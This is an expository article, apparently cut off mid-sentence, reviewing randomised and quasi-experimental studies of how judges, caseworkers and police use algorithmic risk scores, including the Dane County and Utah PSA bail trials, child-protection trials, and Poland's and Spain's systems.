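# Does Human Review Change Algorithmic Decisions? The Quasi-Experimental Evidence

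## Scores, discretion and what the studies measure

An algorithmic risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is in a particular case, usually as a number or a category such as "low" or "high". Judges consult risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, doctors and nurses when looking for patients about to deteriorate, child-protection workers when screening calls about possible abuse, and job-centre staff when sorting unemployed people into groups for help. According to a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute, cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the United States population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools for decisions about defendants.

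Usually a person, such as a judge or caseworker, sees the score and makes the final decision, which may depart from it. Putting a human in the loop is central to regulators' efforts to protect people from algorithmic harm, according to *How Context Matters*, a study of frontline oversight in welfare offices.

Whether this protects anyone depends on what the person does with the score, which researchers have measured in two ways. Some compare the decisions people make with the score to those they would make without it. Others compare the decisions people make with the score to what would happen if the algorithm's rule applied automatically. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same court, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

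### A bail case, from score to decision

Suppose that police in Kentucky arrest a man for shoplifting in 2012. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the procedure that would follow. An algorithm uses risk factors such as earlier failures to appear, pending cases and past convictions to predict the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date. This man has an old conviction and another case pending, and his score falls in the moderate band. Since June 2011, state policy has recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants in the low and moderate bands. The judge, who has a few minutes for the case, hears that the man has just lost his home and sets bail at $1,000 despite the recommendation. The man cannot raise the money and stays in jail.

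The judge's decision is an override because it departs from the recommendation, and a harsh override because it is more severe. Where the recommendation for high scores is detention, a judge who releases a high-scoring defendant makes a lenient override.

People often run the score and the recommendation together, but they are different things. The score is a prediction. The recommendation reflects a policy choice as well, since somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court, ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high, and answer that the choice is normative rather than empirical. Kentucky's officials could have moved the line between moderate and high without altering a single prediction. (The recommendation also moves judges in its own right, apart from the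 score, which is Albright's main finding.)

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge draws on into three parts: *X*, the recorded characteristics that the algorithm also uses; *U*, relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as remorse or a gang tattoo; and *ε*, noise such as fatigue or a misleading impression of someone's manner. The lost home might belong to *U*, if people without a fixed address really do miss more court dates than their records suggest, or it might be *ε*. Discretion improves predictions when judges gain more from *U* than they lose to *ε*, and nobody can tell from first principles whether they do.

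The accuracy of a risk score doesn't show whether judges look at it, or whether they predict better or worse than it does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) of six pretrial tools, whose AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to misbehave has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who does not, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Scores in this range are therefore informative, but a judge could still predict better without them.

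### Four arrangements and two effects

Albright lines up four ways of combining people and algorithms, from the least reliant on the algorithm to the most. For any one case, let *D* stand for the decision, with *D* = 1 if the defendant goes to jail and *D* = 0 if he goes free. Each arrangement would yield some decision in that case, whether or not anyone ever tries it. Statisticians call these would-be results potential outcomes:

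- *D*(H): the human decides alone, with no information from an algorithm.
- *D*(S): the human decides after seeing the score.
- *D*(R): the human decides after seeing the score and a recommendation.
- *D*(A): the algorithm's rule applies automatically, and nobody can depart from it.

"Human alone" does not always mean free judgement. Liu and colleagues borrow from Johnson and Zhang (2022) the idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an agency would do without a predictive model. For bail that is the judge's own discretion, but for housing vouchers it is a set of manual priority categories, so a study of a housing algorithm starts from a quite different baseline.

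With E[ ] for the average over all cases, the two effects are:

Effect of showing the score = E[*D*(S) − *D*(H)]

Effect of human discretion = E[*D*(S) − *D*(A)]

Where officials display a recommendation too, *D*(R) replaces *D*(S) in both lines. A positive number means that more people go to jail.

Subtracting the effect of human discretion from the effect of showing the score cancels *D*(S) and leaves E[*D*(A) − *D*(H)], the gap between the algorithm alone and the human alone. Much research comparing algorithms with judges reports this gap, which doesn't show how large either effect is. Albright adds that it is often the wrong comparison for policy, since people usually make the final decision even where a court has an algorithm.

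The two effects also need different evidence. Once a judge has seen the score, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it, so estimating the effect of showing the score requires a comparable set of cases in which judges did not see it. For the rule, anyone can calculate *D*(A) afterwards from the recorded score and a fixed cut-off, but not what the defendant would have done next.

### What "no effect" means in a hundred cases

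In a hypothetical court, a rule marks 30 of 100 defendants for detention. Deciding on their own, the judges would jail 40, including 20 of the 30 the rule marked.

Suppose the judges receive the scores and ignore them. They jail the same 40 people as before, so showing the scores has no effect. Human discretion still has an effect, because the judges jail 20 people whom the rule would have released and release 10 whom it would have jailed, a net increase of 10 over the rule. Now suppose instead that the judges follow every recommendation. They jail the same 30 people as the rule, so human discretion has no effect, and showing the scores reduces the number jailed by 10.

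So "no effect" may mean that reviewers ignore the algorithm or that they approve everything it produces, depending on which comparison the researchers made. Results from two more courts make the overall evidence less consistent.

| Court | Jailed without the score | Jailed with the score | Overrides | Decisions changed by the score | Effect of showing the score | Effect of human discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
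| Judges ignore the score | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Same judges approve every recommendation | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| Judges already agree with the rule | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges disagree with the rule but approve everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, judges without the score would also have jailed 30 people, but only 10 of them are among the 30 whom the rule marks. When the judges see the score, they jail 20 people they would have released and release 20 they would have jailed. The total stays at 30, so a study that measured only the total would find no effect, even though 40 of every 100 people received a different decision. A null result is therefore a reason to suspect that reviewers ignore the tool, but confirming this requires case-level evidence.

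Some null results do occur because people ignore the tool. Liu and colleagues mention a pilot by Behncke and colleagues (2009) that randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. For criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they report that judges override often. Together, these findings resemble the top row of the table much more than the second. If so, human discretion may have a large effect in those courts, good or bad, even though showing judges the score had little.

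### Why override rates mislead

Agencies rarely publish either effect. Instead, they publish an override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the recommendation. This rate is easy to compute and seems to measure human influence directly.

Three of the courts in the table have an override rate of zero. In one, the score changed no decisions because the judges would have made the same choices without it. In the other two, it changed 30 and 40 decisions. The override rate therefore can't distinguish judges who agree with the score from judges who defer to it. That requires evidence of what the judges would have decided without the score.

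The override rate doesn't measure the effect of human discretion either, even on the decision itself. That effect is the share of harsh overrides minus the share of lenient ones, while the override rate is their sum. In 100 cases, the judges who ignore the score make 20 harsh overrides and 10 lenient ones, which gives an override rate of 30% and an effect of 10 percentage points. With 15 of each, the override rate would still be 30%, but the jail would hold as many people as under the rule. A very low override rate does limit the effect, since 1 override in 100 cases cannot change the detention rate by more than 1 percentage point. But that holds only if the recorded recommendation is what the algorithm would have produced without human influence.

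Poland shows how that condition can fail. From 2014, its job centres used software that assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined the help on offer. The software used 24 items, of which 8 were already on file and 16 were answers that a clerk entered during an interview. The clerk could accept the profile or change it. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that follows automated decision systems, early statistics showed that clerks changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases, and another count put the figure below 4%.

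A natural reading is that the clerks rubber-stamped the result, and there is some support for it. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They also had to write a justification only when they departed from the profile. Yet practice varied from office to office. In many areas the computer's result was final, and in others it was one part of a broader diagnosis. Some clerks, moreover, adjusted the answers they typed in so as to get the profile they wanted. That is discretion, and possibly a lot of it, but it goes into the statistics as agreement. The override rate cannot tell us how often it happened. (The government moved to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis.)

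The second well-known figure comes from Spain, where police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers ask the victim a series of questions, and the software assigns a risk level from none to extreme. Police accept that level about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same percentage, taken from a 2014 study that Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, attributes to Zurita Bayona. The figure is therefore old, and Spain has since changed the system. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after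 criticism*, 2025), and the Interior Ministry now counts cases under a 2025 protocol for "VioGén-2" (*Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén*, 2025).

In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas infers from the 95% acceptance rate that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. They may be, but the inference assumes that officers working without the software would have chosen different levels, which the rate doesn't show. If an experienced officer would have rated most of these women much as the software did, the 95% simply reflects agreement. Officers could also raise the level by hand but not lower it, so an officer who thought a level too high could not record that disagreement.

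Deaths among women with low scores also leave open whether officers deferred to the software. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These deaths are evidence of errors in the scores, but identifying deference would require knowing how officers would have rated the same women without the software.

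### Decisions, later events and groups

Everything so far concerns the decision. Studies also report later outcomes, such as a new arrest, a death or an injury to a child, and how decisions or harms differ between groups. We can't infer the results for one of these from the results for another.

In the Kentucky case, the decision was to set money bail, and the man was detained because he couldn't pay it. A policy could persuade judges to set money bail less often but barely reduce the jail population, if the people it spared would have paid. In hospitals, too, a change in decisions doesn't necessarily help the people affected. Liu and colleagues cite warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that led to more treatment, which benefits patients only if it reaches those who need it. They also cite a different system after which deaths fell in a before-and-after comparison.

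Totals can also hide a change in who bears the burden. In the bottom row of the table, the 20 people newly in jail might all come from one neighbourhood and the 20 newly free from another. The effect of showing a score and the effect of human discretion can also differ for disparities, just as they do for decisions. When one child-welfare agency introduced a screening tool, disparities between racial and socioeconomic groups did not change significantly, but workers using the tool produced smaller disparities than the tool would have produced alone. A study that measured only the effect of showing the score would have missed this effect of discretion.

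### The outcomes nobody sees

Measuring later events, unlike measuring decisions, raises the selective labels problem, in which researchers see the outcome for only some decisions. For example, they can observe pretrial rearrest among defendants whom judges release, but they don't know what detained defendants would have done if released.

The judges who ignore the score agree with the rule on releasing 50 of the 100 defendants, so those 50 cancel out of the comparison. The judges also release 10 people whom the rule would have jailed. Suppose records show that police rearrested 3 of them. The rule would have released 20 people whom the judges jailed, and an unknown number *x* of those 20 would have been rearrested. The effect of human discretion on rearrests is therefore 3 − *x*, where *x* could be anything from 0 to 20. The judges' overrides may have added as many as 3 rearrests or prevented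 as many as 17. More cases of the same kind would not narrow that range, because the missing outcomes all belong to people about whom the judges and the rule disagree. One way to narrow it is to compare judges of different severity who receive their cases at random, since the lenient ones release some of the people whom the strict ones would detain.

Police can often observe the outcome in every case, but only under the course of action they took. A high VioGén level brings protection meant to prevent the violence that the level predicts. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by VioGén's developers, says that risk management comes between prediction and reoffending, and that above the low level the police predict in order to be wrong. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) finds that many high-risk cases have no later assault,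 but some of these apparent false alarms are probably cases where the protection worked. The report considers the ministry's claims of fewer repeat attacks consistent with the data, but warns that it is hard to compare the results with what would happen without the system.

Liu and colleagues explain that comparing the years before and after a court adopts a risk tool often fails to isolate the tool's effect, because tools tend to arrive together with other reforms. A fall in the jail population after adoption may be due more to new policies among prosecutors. Even a single reform can contain several changes. Kentucky's 2011 policy both introduced a recommendation and required judges to consider the score, which some may not have been doing.

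In a quasi-experimental design, something other than the researcher, and unrelated to the merits of the case, determines which cases fall under which arrangement. It may be a rota that allocates defendants to judges, a cut-off that separates two nearly identical scores, a software fault that displays the wrong number, a timetable that brings a tool to one hospital before another, or a rule change that affects only some cases. Each design relies on an assumption that the data can support but not prove, for instance that defendants one point either side of a cut-off are alike in everything else that matters. Each also produces an estimate for particular cases, which may be a poor guide to others, as when defendants near a cut-off differ from those far from it.

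Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike on average. A court can test the effect of showing the score this way, by randomly choosing which judges see it in which cases. Testing the effect of human discretion is harder, because the court would have to let a rule decide some defendants' cases with no judge able to overturn it, and few courts are likely to agree to that.

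## Trials that randomly show or withhold the score

In the simplest trial of a risk score, chance determines whether the decision-maker sees it in a given case. The cases with and without the score then differ only by luck in everything else, including facts that no file records. Let *Z* = 1 if the judge sees the score and *Z* = 0 if not. The difference between the two groups' average decisions is then an estimate of the effect of showing the score:

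E[*D* | *Z* = 1] − E[*D* | *Z* = 0] = E[*D*(S) − *D*(H)]

The same subtraction works for later events. To find out whether showing the score changed the number of rearrests, researchers count rearrests among everyone in each group, jailed or free. They don't need to know what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so selective labels don't bias the comparison.

Randomising access to the score isn't enough to measure the effect of human discretion. No group in such a trial has its cases decided by the rule, so the trial alone doesn't show how defendants would have behaved under it.

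### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known of these trials, which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA gives two six-point scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. Each jurisdiction sets its own separate formula for turning the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the recommendation was either cash bail or a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that costs the defendant nothing.

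A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. If the last digit was even, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them; if it was odd, the judge got no printout. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer cases into either group. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. Because the printout held a recommendation as well as the scores, *D*(R), the judge's decision after seeing both, replaces *D*(S) in the equation above. The trial compares *D*(R) with *D*(H), the judge's decision after seeing neither, so it can't separate the influence of the scores from that of the recommendation or the summary of the defendant's criminal history.

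Staff assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people, using each person's first case from the first 12 months and following it for a year. The judge set cash bail in 243 of the 948 cases with the PSA (25.6%) and 238 of the 943 without it (25.2%). Rates of later misconduct were also similar. New criminal activity followed in 27.3% of cases with the PSA and 28.0% without it, missed court dates in 29.7% and 29.3%, and new violent crime in 6.3% and 5.2%. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

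The printout affected the judge's decisions more than these totals suggest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions with the recommendations case by case, and found that the two agreed more often when the judge could see the PSA, by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The PSA must therefore have changed at least one decision in twenty or so. Counts in a 2024 version of the paper show where the extra agreement came from. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge set cash bail in 43% of cases without seeing the PSA and 52% after seeing it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the PSA and 11% after seeing it. The PSA apparently made the judge harsher with some people and more lenient with others, and the two changes cancelled out in the total.

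Women may have fared better with the PSA. The judge set cash bail for 41 of 196 women without it and 33 of 204 with it. Men with high scores seem to have fared worse with it. Imai and colleagues call the evidence for both findings suggestive, which seems right given the numbers. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### Comparing three systems with two groups

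Ben-Michael and colleagues use the Dane County trial to compare how many mistakes occur when bail is set by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They make this comparison even though no defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone.

What counts as a mistake depends on what a person would do if released on a signature bond. If the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, that is a false positive. If the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is rearrested, that is a false negative. A true negative is a signature bond for someone who then behaves well. Since people disagree about how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a new crime, the framework lets a false positive count ℓ times as much as a false negative:

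Loss = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

With ℓ = 1 this is simply the share of all decisions that are wrong.

To compare the judge with and without the PSA, researchers need the difference in each kind of mistake. False negatives are visible, because they all occur among people who got a signature bond. False positives are hidden, because nobody knows how a person with cash bail would have behaved without it. But the two groups contain the same share of people who would have behaved well, give or take chance, and each of these people got either a signature bond or cash bail. Writing TN for the share of true negatives and FP for the share of false positives,

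TN(with) + FP(with) = TN(without) + FP(without)

and so

FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with).

Both terms on the right are visible. We never learn how many false positives the judge makes under either arrangement, only how much the number changes, and the change is all the comparison requires. (The 2025 journal version prints this last identity with the sign reversed, but the theorem built on it is correct.)

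The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes illustrate this. Without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 211 people who went on to a new offence (22.4% of the group) and 494 who didn't (52.4%). With the PSA, the figures were 202 (21.3%) and 503 (53.1%). False negatives fell by about 1 point. True negatives rose by a little under 1 point, so false positives fell by the same amount. Altogether, the judge's error rate was a little under 2 points lower with the PSA, but the 95% confidence interval on this simple calculation runs from about 9 points lower to 5 or 6 points higher.

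Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the defendants' characteristics, use slightly updated data, and find no significant change in the judge's accuracy. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. The result rules out a large change in accuracy, but not a modest gain or loss.

The PSA alone is harder to assess because randomisation doesn't reveal all its mistakes. As in the hypothetical court, only the cases where the judge and the PSA disagree matter. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and their behaviour is on record. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved under one is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst cases for the PSA, then narrow the range using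 the other group, in which the judge saw the PSA and released more of the people it would have released.

A rough calculation shows why the range can still be informative. About 5% of people in the trial went on to a new violent crime. Suppose the figure was 10% among the 195. The judge would then have been right about some 175 of them and wrong about 20, a lead of 155 over the formula. The judge would still be ahead even if the formula were right about all 89 of the others. For new crimes of any kind, suppose 40% of the 195 offended. The judge's lead would then be only 39, and the 89 unseen outcomes could be enough to put the formula ahead.

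The actual estimates follow this pattern. The PSA alone would produce significantly more false positives than the judge, and for new violent crime it would also produce more mistakes overall. There is no clear difference in false negatives. (A bail study that relies on random assignment of cases to judges, discussed in the next section, finds that most judges do worse than an algorithm.)

This result concerns the recommendation and tells us much less about the scores. The formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, when about 5% went on to a new violent crime, and any rule that harsh will produce many false positives. Dane County could keep the scores and raise the threshold for recommending cash bail. The conclusion also depends on ℓ, the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. In the 2024 version, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge alone is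 preferable when ℓ is at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for new violent crime. At lower values the evidence is ambiguous. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now-old language model, and its decisions were also harsher and less accurate than the judge's.

The method relies on fewer assumptions than most, but they matter. It assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the PSA, so that the printout can affect their behaviour only through the bail decision. It also assumes that showing the PSA in one case doesn't alter the judge's decision in another, which is doubtful for reasons given below. The definition of a mistake also ignores what cash bail achieves. If a judge sets cash bail for someone who would offend with or without it, the decision counts as correct, although the bail prevented nothing. This is a real possibility because people can pay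 and leave. In the group without the PSA, 53 of the 238 people with cash bail went on to commit a new offence.

### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, with data on 9,855 people's first cases. This time the researchers randomised defendants, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group. The setting was also quite different, because Utah judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing and with nobody speaking for the defence or the prosecution. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they chose to look up, and the PSA if the defendant was in the group assigned to it.

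The table compares the two trials. Each figure is a percentage of all cases in the group, calculated from the published counts and shares. For Utah, "cash bail" in the first row covers every recommendation other than release without bail.

| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends cash bail | 36.5 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
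| Judge sets cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 | 81.7 | 76.4 |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Across nearly 10,000 cases in Utah, showing the PSA reduced the use of cash bail by about 5 percentage points, well beyond what chance would produce. The share of defendants with new criminal activity within two years works out to about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it. Chance could explain that gap, though a small rise in crime remains possible.

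Human discretion has a much larger effect on decisions in both places, but in opposite directions. When shown the PSA, the Dane County judge set cash bail about 10 percentage points less often than the formula recommended, while the Utah judges set it about 40 points more often. Compared with the same tool's recommendations, human review was therefore more lenient in Dane County and harsher in Utah.

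The Utah judges may have responded more because they started much further from the recommendations and so had more room to move towards them. They also had less other information, since they decided without lawyers or the defendant present. But the sites differ in so many ways that two trials can't settle the reason. Even in Utah, the response was limited. When the PSA recommended release, judges who could see the recommendation still set cash bail 72% of the time, compared with 80% when they couldn't.

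*Triage Score* proposes a way to assess whether all those harsh overrides were mistakes, taking into account how cash bail affects offending. It distinguishes defendants who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those whom cash bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would push into offending. To estimate how decisions perform across these types, Imai and colleagues assume that, among defendants with the same file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the defendants would behave. This assumption is more plausible than usual because the researchers have everything the judges read. Randomising the PSA does not guarantee it, however, because judges still made their own bail decisions.

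### Child-protection trials find larger benefits

Child-protection agencies receive far more reports of possible abuse or neglect than they can look into closely, so staff have to choose which to pursue. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether workers at a US agency had an algorithm's help with that choice. The trial covered 4,681 cases, according to the paper's revised abstract. It was half complete when Grimon and Mills presented *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* at a workshop in 2021.

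Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the tool. Admissions related to maltreatment fell more broadly, especially among disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated fewer Black children. Hospital data have an advantage over rearrest data because a hospital records an injured child whether or not the agency opened an investigation. But serious injuries are uncommon even among reported children, so a large percentage fall may reflect a small number of children.

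In early results, workers with the tool were less likely than workers without it to investigate families with high scores, and more likely to investigate families with low ones, which suggests that the benefit did not come from following the scores. Grimon and Mills argue that the tool improved how workers examined the other information in front of them, which the algorithm had emphasised. If so, the score helped workers use their discretion better, and researchers who measured only how often workers complied with it would have missed the benefit or counted it as a failure.

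A newer trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a more conventional pattern. It randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County received a score alongside the usual records, for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Part of that fall may follow from the placements, because a child who has left home no longer lives with the adults in the original report, so injuries would be a more independent test.

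Both trials estimate the effect of showing a score. Neither had a group in which the algorithm alone chose the families, so we can't infer from the benefits whether workers' departures from the score helped or hurt. The benefits are still a reason not to generalise from bail. Child-protection workers can investigate only a limited number of families, and a score may help them choose which ones even if it would be a poor guide to what action to take.

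### When people ignore the tool, or see only one version of it

Unlike the bail trials, the Swiss employment trial randomised caseworkers. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, gave the system to a random half of the caseworkers in several job centres and kept the other half as a control group. The system based its suggestions on predictions of how each jobseeker would fare after each available programme. Caseworkers kept full discretion and, as noted earlier, largely ignored the tool. The pilot took place in 2005 and involved 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*.

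Because the caseworkers mostly disregarded the suggestions, the trial can't show whether following them would have helped anyone find work. It is a fair test of giving caseworkers such a system and letting them decide how to use it, which is what many agencies do. The sample is effectively smaller than the number of jobseekers, because those with the same caseworker are affected by that person's habits, so the precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of caseworkers. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* offers a possible reason the suggestions were ignored, noting that caseworkers in other countries seem to have been hostile to these systems wherever governments tried them.

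*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university, covering 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for every applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. They randomized only which model's score the officer saw.

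Neither model was known to be inferior, so the design avoids the ethical problem of harming some applicants by deliberately giving officers a score from a worse model. Showing officers the more favourable of the two scores made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

The experiment shows that arbitrary differences between two models didn't affect the officers' decisions. It measures neither of the two effects defined earlier, because every officer saw a score and no rule admitted anybody. Without a group that saw no score, it also can't show whether officers relied on what the models had in common. It doesn't show that the officers chose well either, since there is no agreed standard for the right admissions decision. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the officers' professional judgement, but it is equally consistent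 with officers hardly looking at the score.

### A judge who sees some scores may change other decisions

The equation at the start of this section assumes that a decision depends only on whether the judge sees the score in that case. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. It's a particular worry in the Dane County trial, where a single judge made every decision, with the PSA in half the cases and without it in the rest (Raji and Liu, 2025, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*).

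Such a judge might learn from the printouts which facts the PSA treats as important, and start giving them more weight in the other cases too. Decisions in both groups would then change, and the trial would understate the effect. Or the judge might want to treat everyone alike, and so disregard a printout that is missing in half the cases.

Raji and Liu build models in which a judge's willingness to follow the algorithm depends on earlier cases. In the first, willingness rises with the share of cases in which the judge has seen a recommendation. In the hypothetical court described earlier, judges would jail 40 of 100 defendants on their own and 30 if they followed every recommendation. If they follow recommendations only once they have seen them in more than 60% of cases, a trial that shows the score in half of cases would find no effect. The court might then drop the tool, although showing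 the score in every case would reduce the number jailed from 40 to 30.

The bias can also go the other way. In a second model, judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings, and respond less as the warnings increase. A trial that shows half of the warnings would then overestimate the effect of a full rollout. In a third model, judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make errors. These models of behavior are hypothetical, but they show that a trial's design can affect its result. Raji and Liu also simulate different designs with the Dane County data, and the estimated effect changes.

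Imai and colleagues found no evidence of spillovers between cases in the Dane County trial. But they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect any (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*).

One remedy is to randomise twice. Researchers first randomly assign each judge a share of cases in which to see the score, such as none, a quarter, half or all, and then randomly choose which cases those are. If judges respond to a given score the same way regardless of their share, interference is probably small. If they don't, the judges who see every score are the best guide to a full rollout. Raji and Liu note that experimenters have long used such two-level designs to study job programmes, but rarely to study people working with algorithms.

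### Responses change with practice

People may use a tool differently on the thousandth case than on the first, even if the tool doesn't change. They may come to approve whatever it recommends, click past its warnings, or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They separate four effects on outcomes at a given time. The *global effect* compares people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it. The *immediate effect* compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it. The *habituation effect* compares long-standing users with first-time users. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool after long use with people who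 have never had it, which shows whether using it has left them better or worse at working without it.

Suppose doctors who have never had a warning system miss 10 cases of an illness per 1,000 patients. In their first week with one they miss 7, so the immediate effect is −3. After a year they have begun to dismiss warnings and miss 9, so the habituation effect is +2 (9 versus 7) and the global effect is −1 (9 versus 10). If the hospital then switches the system off, they miss 12 because they have stopped checking for themselves, so the skilling effect is +2 (12 versus 10).

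Suppose a trial shows the warnings for a random half of each doctor's patients, and this is enough to change the doctors' behaviour in both ways. The doctors miss 9 cases per 1,000 with the warnings and 12 without them, so the estimated benefit is 3 cases per 1,000, three times the benefit of introducing the system permanently. The comparison between the two groups of patients is unbiased, but the group without warnings no longer shows what doctors do when they have never had the system.

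Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design that randomises decision-makers instead of cases. One group always has the tool, one never has it, one receives it at staggered dates, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool measures the immediate effect, and comparing them with long-standing users measures habituation. The group that loses the tool is used to measure the skilling effect. Hospital trials that introduce an alert at one site after another already use staggered starts, but staggered withdrawals are unusual. The design is meant for tools that stay fixed during the trial and recommend a single action, so it does not suit many trials of language models.

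The drawback of this design is that it needs many decision-makers to give precise results. Randomising cases lets researchers compare the same judge's decisions with and without the score, which removes differences between judges from the estimate. Randomising decision-makers brings those differences back in. A simpler trial that gives the tool to some decision-makers throughout and never to others can estimate the global effect more efficiently, but it can't separate first reactions from habits. The Dane County trial had only one judge, so it could not have used either design.

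## Random assignment of cases to judges

None of the bail trials let a rule decide a case, so they show only part of what would have happened if one had. Many courts, however, assign cases to judges by rota, so the judge a defendant gets depends on the time of the arrest rather than the facts of the case. Over hundreds of cases, the judges on a given shift receive much the same mix of defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so their records include outcomes that are missing from the strict judges' records.

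Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use these differences to test whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. (The detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results.) They study 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges to produce one score for the risk of a new crime and another for the risk of missing court. It recommends detention for defendants in the top band for new crime and release, sometimes with regular check-ins, for everyone else.

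Judges there usually decide before the hearing, using a report that shows the scores, the recommendation, the charges and some personal details. They then announce the decision by video link in a hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes. The study examines the effect of human discretion. It can't measure the effect of showing judges the scores, because every judge saw them.

### Holding the release rate fixed

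A judge may override a recommendation because she thinks the algorithm's estimate of the defendant's risk is wrong, or because she agrees with its ranking of defendants but thinks the city has drawn the line between release and detention in the wrong place. Only the first kind of override tests her ability to predict. Comparing misconduct under the judge's decisions with misconduct under the recommendations would mix the two kinds, because a judge who releases more people will usually release more high-risk defendants.

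Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. For judge *j*, the effect of discretion is

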